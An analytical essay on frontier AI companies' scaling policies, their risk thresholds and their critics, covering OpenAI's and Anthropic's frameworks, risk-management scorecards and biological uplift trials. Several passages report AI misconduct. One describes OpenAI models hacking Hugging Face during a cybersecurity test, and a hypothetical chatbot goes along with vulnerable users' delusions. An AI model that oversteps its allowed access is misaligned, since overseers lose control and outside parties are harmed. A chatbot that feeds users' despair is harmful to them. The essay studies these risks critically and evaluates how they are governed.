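Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with earlier technology), and either instantaneous or irremediable. In April 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Persuasion, which OpenAI used to track, was no longer among them.

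Coggins and colleagues compared these three areas with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework calls for some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. The other 18 include overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

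The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The categories differ greatly in severity, and few would expect a policy about mass death to cover offensive language. OpenAI also calls the framework one part of a "safety stack", and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for about a dozen other problems, including bias, deception and made-up facts.

The critics can make a better argument from the conditions themselves. Measurability, unlike a danger's plausibility or severity, depends on which tests exist. OpenAI has a practical reason to require it, since an if-then commitment needs a test to trigger it. But the policy's format then partly determines which dangers count. The last condition also excludes many harms that build up gradually, however large they become.

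Kasirzadeh found a similar limit in Anthropic's first policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Models that are harmless individually might be dangerous in combination, for example if an attacker divided a task among them. A model might also contribute to a disaster indirectly, by helping to start an arms race between states or by being used for propaganda that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. Anthropic's Risk Reports now consider the overall danger from its models, which is better than judging each one separately, but an attacker can also combine models from different companies.

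Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact and tracing long chains of cause and effect, but doubts that the results would carry over reliably to the real world. So the critics can identify dangers that the thresholds miss without having a test that would catch them. Some dangers may have no such test, and for those a developer would need another kind of rule.

### A harm that no threshold would catch

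Mulligan, Marda and Wang mention reports that chatbots have damaged people's mental and physical health. An imaginary case shows why a scaling policy would miss such harm. A company is about to release a chatbot that is patient, agreeable and available all night. After the release, most people use it for homework or recipes, but a few who are lonely or unwell talk to it for hours every day. Over several weeks it goes along with their delusions or despair, and some of them injure or kill themselves.

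Testers looking for dangerous abilities would find nothing unusual, because the chatbot cannot help anyone make a weapon and its pleasant conversation is what the company sells. Its filter blocks instructions for suicide in the short exchanges that testers try, but the effect of safety training can wear off in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. Much of the danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the app sends messages urging people to come back, whether anyone at home notices a change in the user, and whether the user can see a doctor.

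To use invented figures, if the chatbot had a billion users and gravely injured or killed one in 200,000 of them in a year, it would have 5,000 victims. That would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which Coggins and colleagues quote and which includes any event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people. The same model with a thousand users would probably hurt nobody. Because the danger doesn't begin at any particular level of ability, a capability threshold can't be set for it.

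The case would probably fail OpenAI's conditions too. Measuring the danger properly would take months of use by real people. The company could also argue that the harm is not sudden and that it can change the product once reports come in, though this would not help the people whose harm was reported first.

Carmakers must meet a stricter standard. As the Knight Institute essay explains, they have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if a contract or the law forbids it. By that standard, a chatbot company would have to plan for people who talk all night, whatever its terms of service said. It might limit session length, stop sending reminders, or arrange for clinicians to study conversations that went wrong. Some of these measures are technical, but the company would need to learn from doctors and families which ones to use.

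Mulligan, Marda and Wang illustrate their own approach with sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. In 2024 the US government obtained voluntary promises from AI developers to remove nude images from the training data of some models and to test repeatedly for abusive output. Payment firms promised to help cut off businesses that produce or publish nonconsensual sexual images, and Microsoft promised to try to remove copies from its search results when victims reported them. A law passed in 2025 requires platforms to take the images down on request. Mulligan, Marda and Wang would give a larger role to organisations such as StopNCII, which works with victims and keeps a database that companies can use to recognise the images.

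That approach to image abuse can draw on victims' reports, and companies can correct their mistakes, but a policy against engineered pandemics cannot depend on either. Governments could still identify in advance every step that could lead to an attack and give tasks to DNA suppliers and hospitals as well as AI companies. But success against image abuse would not show that this works for a catastrophe that has never happened.

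### Who judges the danger and the remedy

A safeguard also depends on the organisation that runs it. Raji and Dobbe compared a well-known 2016 list of AI safety problems with real failures. The list's first author, Dario Amodei, is now Anthropic's chief executive. In one of those failures, an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Uber had a procedure that let managers check afterwards whether operators had been paying attention, but they rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

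The accident partly supports the case for scaling policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its channel for reporting violations are meant to prevent this kind of neglect. But Uber had supervision on paper too, so outsiders learn little from knowing that a procedure exists.

Companies also learn less than they might think from a successful red-teaming exercise. Kasirzadeh points out that the testers may be less inventive than a real attacker. Even good testers cannot prove that no weaknesses remain, so someone has to decide when they have tried hard enough. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had no pass mark, which left that decision to the company.

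Khlaaf and Myers West object to how Google DeepMind's framework uses the term "safety case". In older safety-critical industries, engineers write a safety case to show, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, judged against a target that already exists. Google DeepMind's framework describes basing the target for a safeguard on a safety case. If the company's argument for safety helps determine how much safety is needed, the argument is no longer an independent check.

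At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and is responsible for its resources. Coggins and colleagues note that the executive can also decide without the group, although the board may reverse the decision. They conclude that OpenAI's framework guarantees no protective measures. That is literally true, but they support it partly by observing that the framework is only a PDF file, an objection that would apply equally to a very strict voluntary policy. Their evidence about who appoints and overrules whom is more useful.

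Mulligan, Marda and Wang explain why this arrangement would be unsatisfactory even in a well-meaning company. They draw on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who wrote that anyone setting and enforcing industry standards needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the practical capacity to do the work. AI companies have the expertise and capacity, but they are not independent of their own products and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. Abbott and Snidal thought that standards written by companies might lack legitimacy for these reasons, even if the companies were sincere.

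### How a choice about risk becomes a test result

Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that deciding how much of it to accept requires attention to public attitudes and values. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over this decision, including how many deaths are tolerable.

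Anthropic's first policy gave "thousands of deaths" as an example of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh asks why the threshold should not be 10,000 or 100,000, and who has the authority to set it. Once a company has chosen a definition and a threshold, its staff can test a model and report that it falls below the threshold. The tests may be well designed and the report accurate. But the result looks like a technical finding to readers, even though the company made the most disputable judgement months or years earlier, when it set the threshold.

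The nuclear comparison favors public institutions less than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr himself recommended a limit for the risk from nuclear power, and Dahl chose nuclear weapons as an example of decisions that citizens had lost to specialists. Experts will probably draft the limits for any complicated technology, but the board of an AI company can amend its own policy, while nuclear operators cannot rewrite the regulator's rules. Khlaaf and Myers West also want numerical limits on risk, as do specialists in risk management who have no particular objection to experts.

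### Mowshowitz on "operational excellence"

People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe have a related complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made it in December 2026 in reply to an essay in which Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI. Amodei wrote that the risks can never be zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small."

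Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level through "operational excellence, combined with a moderate amount of caution", because he thinks Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy makes sense only if they can. Otherwise, in his view, Anthropic is encouraging a race to build superintelligence while setting a "woefully inadequate" standard. He complains that Amodei asserts the premise without arguing for it.

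Mowshowitz concedes that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. His objection concerns much more capable systems. He was answering Amodei's essay, not the scaling policy, but the policy rests on a similar premise because it pairs dangerous abilities with safeguards that would make it acceptable to continue. Anthropic has already accepted that the premise fails for a company acting alone in the case of security against the most capable state hackers.

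He has also questioned whether the companies are operationally excellent. His earlier post *The Pacing of the Frontier* described how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. If a leading developer supervises its training this way, better operations would help a great deal, but nobody can assume that the companies already have them.

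In his essay, Amodei calls for checks beyond company management, including laws on risk assessment and testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a limit on how fast AI may improve AI. These proposals answer some of the criticism about self-assessment. They do not settle the argument about the premise, because Mowshowitz doubts that the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is high enough.

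Mowshowitz fears what a sufficiently capable model might do, while Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks speculative and accuse AI companies of using them to escape established safety standards. But Mowshowitz and the sociotechnical critics both doubt that a carefully run process settles whether a company should be building the system. Dobbe also addresses this question and concludes that for many safety-critical purposes people should use something simpler than general-purpose AI, or no AI at all. The scaling policies have no procedure for reaching that conclusion, which leaves them in the solutionism trap.

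### Whether a policy on catastrophe must cover everything

The companies can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that a policy on catastrophic risk need not cover every harm, just as a fire code need not deal with food poisoning. Other company rules cover everyday misuse, and courts and regulators can act after an injury in ways they could not after an engineered pandemic. A policy that tried to cover everything might also distract staff from the few irreversible disasters.

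*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues the opposite, that people should judge efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between them. But severity and permanence are not arbitrary grounds for special treatment. This reply therefore answers the complaint that OpenAI's framework covers only three of 24 risk categories. It also answers much of the general criticism of AI safety, insofar as critics expect one document to do everything a legal system does.

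The argument for keeping scaling policies narrow is less convincing for the chatbot, because a narrow policy is harmless only if something else adequately covers the remaining risks. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework has no specific guidelines on safeguards for the risks it leaves out, and they cite a news report that OpenAI would add parental controls to ChatGPT after a teenager's suicide. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. This doesn't show that the research caused the cuts, but it is a reason to check whether anyone is in charge of dealing with everyday harms.

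The reply does not cover slow or indirect catastrophes. A war that grew out of an AI arms race would be as catastrophic as a pandemic, so a company cannot exclude it as an everyday harm. The honest reason for leaving it out is that no test of a model before release would detect it. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it left persuasion out of version 2, saying that nobody understood it well enough. Giving such a reason is better than giving none, but someone still needs to monitor the danger.

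Even if biological weapons were the only danger from AI, company staff would still decide how much risk is acceptable and judge whether their safeguards had kept risk to that level. Adding a threshold for mental health would not change this, because the same people would set it.

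## The case that the policies are not rigorous enough as risk management

People who study safety in other dangerous industries often complain that AI companies make too little use of expert methods, whereas the sociotechnical critics think scaling policies leave too much to experts. The operator of a nuclear plant has to work out how the plant could fail, estimate how often each failure would happen, and show that the risk stays below a limit set in advance. Scaling policies contain no estimate of how likely a disaster would still be with the safeguards in place.

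### The comparison with ISO 31000

In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) argued that other industries already had better versions of the same ideas. The writer had spent several months studying safety standards, mainly nuclear ones, and was working on AI standards in European and international bodies.

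The post compares METR's original design with ISO 31000, general guidelines on risk from the International Organization for Standardization. METR started from warning signs in the model. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much and what kind of risk it may take, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will combine several risks. It then analyses how harm could occur and how well its controls work, and compares the result with the limit it chose. Capability tests would still be useful in such a scheme, but mainly for monitoring, to confirm that an earlier assessment still holds, whereas in the scaling policies they replace the assessment.

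The first of three main complaints was that the thresholds were vague and nobody had quantified the risk. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that a model at the ASL-3 level could survive on its own in the real world. That might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and if a model did survive, outsiders could not tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky. METR had suggested a threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could match a specialist at developing a biological weapon. simeon_c asked whether it would be fine if only a tenth of them could, which nobody can answer without a limit on the harm itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a useful test of whether a threshold is specific enough: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

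The second complaint was that the policies had no process for finding all the risks. Nuclear accidents have often surprised the people running the plant. At Fukushima several things went wrong at once, and the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list will miss the others, including those that arise when two of a model's abilities combine. The third complaint was about the escape clause, which simeon_c nicknamed the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the ground that its rivals are worse. Any company could use the clause, since they all think they are among the good ones.

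ISO 31000 is a modest benchmark, as simeon_c admitted. Risk specialists from fields such as medical devices consider the ISO guidelines extremely weak, and an organisation that follows them still chooses its own limits. simeon_c also asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 model, and reports answers several times more than 1 per cent, up to 5 per cent. The post does not explain how many answered or how they reached their figures, so the estimates fall short of the standard it sets for companies. One commenter replied that everyone already agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether they made good regulation easier to pass later.

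### Limits from other industries

Other industries often set very exact limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

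The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, was early to apply such figures to a scaling policy. In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), its researchers Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues checked Anthropic's first policy against guidance from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The guidance listed 27 practices, and they concentrated on seven they considered essential.

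Some critics praised Anthropic for promising to pause when safeguards were missing and for setting safety targets instead of listing steps to complete. But they noted that the policy hardly mentioned telling governments about dangerous results, a duty that version 2 later included in part, and that outsiders would verify individual test results only at ASL-4. Their main objection was that the thresholds were too vague to check. A model reached ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about what was significant.

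Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed using the limits on "societal risk" that regulators set for single events that kill many people. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the scale Anthropic gives as an example of a catastrophe, the maximum tolerances in a survey of several countries and industries ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. British safety regulators set the 1 in 10,000 limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The 1 in 10 billion limit applies to hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic and may be unrealistic for many of them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested choosing the ASL-4 threshold from this range and setting the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

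By this measure, Anthropic's draft threshold for ASL-4 looked far too high. A model would reach it by becoming the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons, which implies a danger at least equal to that from all other sources. One estimate put the existing chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people at over 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the most lenient limit in the survey. A relative threshold also rises with the risk from other sources, so if biotechnology made attacks without AI more common, the danger from AI could grow just as much without reaching the threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore wanted companies to measure the absolute risk that a model adds.

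The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the proposed range covers a factor of a million, so it leaves most of the decision open. Second, Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied their limits to the risk before safeguards, to determine when protection is needed, whereas British nuclear regulators limit the risk that people near a working plant actually face. A company could adopt the trigger and still not know how much risk its safeguards had to remove. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought a government agency or an industry body should eventually define standard thresholds.

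### What the scorecards measure

The most detailed check of the policies came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and older industries. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them against a limit, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a company received one of seven scores from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how fully and firmly its policy covered it, so "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the policies and two others reviewed the scores.

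| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Finding risks | Analysis | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 | 33 |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 |
| Amazon | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| xAI | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
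| NVIDIA | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Naver | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Median | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Best of every policy combined | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 |

The results support all three complaints from 2023. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. xAI came fairly close on severity, naming more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but gave no acceptable probability. No company set a measurable pass mark for its filters, such as a maximum share of attempts allowed past them. Nine of the twelve scored zero for looking for risks outside the known categories, and the other three scored 10 per cent.

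Cohere left the danger of AI escaping human control out of its policy partly because research on it lacked "methodological maturity". An engineer trained in nuclear safety would draw the opposite conclusion, because a nuclear operator has to show that a plant is safe, and not understanding a danger is therefore a reason to hold back. Much of the disagreement over scaling policies is about who should bear this burden of proof. The companies generally act once there is evidence of danger, though Anthropic partly reverses the burden for the dangers on its list by requiring staff to show that a model is well short of a threshold.

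The last row of the table shows the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision from any policy for each criterion. It would get 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow risk committees and internal auditors from banking or aviation now, while good ways to estimate the risk from AI may not exist yet. So part of the missing rigour is organisational. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

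Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written policies, so an unsafe company could still score well by promising tests that it later ran badly, or by setting a threshold too high to catch anything. xAI had promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. SaferAI staff helped write the framework that the criteria come from, and SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, with its policy. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy and predate the version 3 rewrite of February 2026, which GovAI examined.

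Other scorecards rank the companies differently because they measure different things. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at research and other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *2026 Summer AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in six areas with the help of an independent panel. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These grades also reflect matters such as documented harms, so they are weak evidence of whether the policies had improved. The institute found that even the updated policies had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

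### From a capability to a probability

A company that wanted to meet these demands would have to turn a test result into a risk. The simplest way is to multiply four quantities:

added deaths per year = people able to try × share of them who try each year × added chance of success × deaths per success

The figures in this example are invented. A million people have the education and money to attempt a biological attack with a model's help. Each has a one in 100 million chance of trying in a given year, which amounts to one attempt a century. The model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by half a percentage point, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

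Multiplying the first three figures gives a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an attack that would have failed without the model. Multiplying that by 100,000 deaths gives an average of five deaths a year. The average is a little misleading, because almost every year would have no deaths and one rare year would have 100,000. This is why regulators set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the company could release the model.

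If one person in 10 million tries, ten times as many as before, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 2,000 and the average to 50 deaths, which is five times the limit. The model is the same in both cases, and no test of its abilities could show which assumption about attackers is right.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to show where a capability threshold should go. The limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a model to add one percentage point to the chance of success if there is one attempt a century, but only a tenth of a point if there is one a decade. A laboratory trial with a few hundred volunteers is much too small to detect an increase of a tenth of a point.

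Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a serious attempt at this calculation, using past cases, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. The study covers only epidemics caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. Righetti estimated that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range around the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 8,000, with a range almost as wide.

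The estimate is still useful despite this wide range. The increase of roughly 0.9 percentage points is about ninety times the most lenient limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found, so it would be far above that limit even if Righetti had overstated it tenfold. Uncertainty matters more when the estimate is close to the limit, as in the invented example. It also matters when a company must judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, because that adds another uncertain figure to the calculation. The method is still young, and a 2026 report from a technical workshop on the subject is titled *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

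### Why numbers divide the critics

Critics of technocracy have reasons both to want risk quantified and to distrust the resulting numbers. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI held to established risk thresholds. Mulligan, Marda and Wang distrust practices that suit the expertise of powerful companies, and complicated calculations suit that expertise especially well.

A published limit would make the company's choice much easier to challenge. People who know no biology could ask why they should accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a massacre every year, or point out that ten companies with the same limit could together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches by replacing separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit for all three. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit would let outsiders see when a company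 weakened its standards.

The estimate that the company compares with this limit is much harder to challenge, because the public sees little of the evidence behind it. Companies know what their models can do, and governments have the intelligence on possible attackers. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the calculation would lend those estimates a "veneer of plausibility". A company that gets an alarming test result has to explain it under a capability threshold, but under a risk threshold it could accept the result and still lower its estimate by assuming fewer attackers.

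Estimating risk numerically could loosen a policy as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues think that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, without considering how likely that is, and that this can make capability thresholds too strict. They may be right, but a company could relax its rules because of a convenient estimate as well as an honest one. They suggest having regulators check the figures, or asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack. Righetti put the model online so that readers could enter their own assumptions and at least see which ones matter.

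The limits in other industries also involve value judgements. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify a death, and measured that benefit by airline revenue. That method would work badly for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. American oil and gas facilities have stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons because someone decided that vulnerable people deserved more protection, which a calculation of total deaths would not have shown.

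Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help decide where the capability thresholds should go, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests are more reliable than estimates of risk. This would give the capability thresholds a stated reason, which they now lack, without making a release depend on one doubtful estimate. It would do less for harms that nobody can yet count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators may want to start with deaths, which are relatively easy to measure, but warn them not to neglect discrimination, disinformation and social disruption just because those are harder to measure. A company that set thresholds only for deaths would have a more rigorous policy, but the policy would still leave out most of what the sociotechnical critics worry about.

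## Whether test results settle the decision

The compromise that Koessler and colleagues recommend assumes a company can tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has had to decide this repeatedly since 2025, for biological weapons and for the automation of AI research, and it has published much of its evidence. The test scores narrowed the choice, but executives still had to decide the difficult cases.

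### The biological tests of May 2025

The first difficult case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Staff had to establish whether either model could significantly help someone with a basic science education make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document published with the models, describes the tests, one of which was a planning exercise.

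Outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 per cent for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group with Opus 4, and every participant made critical errors.

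Anthropic had decided that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of 5 times or more would significantly increase it. The gain from Opus 4 was 2.53 times, below the lower figure, but Anthropic thought it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the figures were rough. The averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true values lay at opposite ends of those margins, the gain could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3. The measured gain also could not have reached 5 times, because the control group averaged 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have scored only four times that.

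| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise, gain over control group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same as above | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
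| Laboratory skills benchmark | Reaching the human level in all four parts | 3 | 0 |

The other results conflicted. Opus 4 passed the upper line on one virology task and landed between the lines on the other, which called for more evaluation. It did slightly worse than older Claude models on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. For a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic had planned to treat the experts' average of 22.1 per cent as the danger line. Every model tested beat that average, including the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the line no longer helped to decide which models needed stronger safeguards. The scores still showed how the models compared. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

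The decision about Sonnet 4 also required judgement. The model scored above the lower line on both virology tasks, so those tasks did not rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic ruled this out based on the other evidence, including the planning exercise, although the participants in that exercise had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model.

### Activating ASL-3 without an answer

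One internal team summarised the test results and another criticised them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then put Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards and left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protection. Version 2 of its policy required staff to show that a model was well short of the threshold, and they could not show this for Opus 4.

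Anthropic had settled on the stronger safeguards before it had these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have them whether or not they proved necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Engineers could hardly have built them in the short time between testing a model and releasing it. The tests of Opus 4 therefore did not trigger the safeguards, although a simple if-then rule would suggest that they did. The tests mainly allowed Anthropic to exempt Sonnet 4 from the stronger standard and satisfied the company that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4.

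The new safeguards included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Anthropic said in its announcement that it might remove the safeguards if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still described "significant uncertainty" about the danger from Opus 4 and all more capable models. By then the company required ASL-3 for any model whose general abilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, and it reserved its expensive trials with human participants for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protection. Finding out whether a new model is as capable as Opus 4 is much easier than finding out whether it is dangerous, but nobody has established how dangerous Opus 4 itself is.

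Anthropic resolved its doubts in favour of safety but did not apply the precaution everywhere. Until April 2026, eleven months after the activation, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

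### A trial in a real laboratory

Written plans are weak evidence of whether a novice could do the practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

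The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use search engines, videos and discussion forums, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value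 below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

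People could use these results to argue for either relaxing or keeping the safeguards. Those who favour relaxing them could point to the main result and to the upper end of the range, which was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had found acceptable in its planning exercise (though the two trials measured different things). Their opponents could reply that the AI group got further, that 40 per cent of its members never showed a model a picture of their work, and that a determined attacker might learn to use the technology better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

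Even so, specialists learned from the experiment. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. After they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

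### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this predicament a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk is low, but these results are not strong evidence that the risk is high. Better evidence takes so long to gather that more powerful models are out before a study ends. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which may have been the one in Boston, and found those results ambiguous too.

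A co-author of the Boston trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but finding people able to organise such work was a bigger obstacle than money. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the faster tests done in between. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial turned out badly. This would not work if the company could not withdraw the model, for example because it had published the weights, or if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

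An if-then commitment therefore needs a rule for when nobody knows whether the condition is true. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy treated unresolved doubt as if the threshold had been crossed. That rule is workable for a company's own safeguards, but it gives other companies and governments little reason to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross before they caused serious danger but after the evidence was strong enough to win support for global action. He expects a long period between those two points.

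### When the test became a staff survey

The same difficulty arose with AI research. Under version 2, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold when it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. (Version 3 later rewrote this threshold.) When the company released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that ruling out such thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it repeated the warning for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

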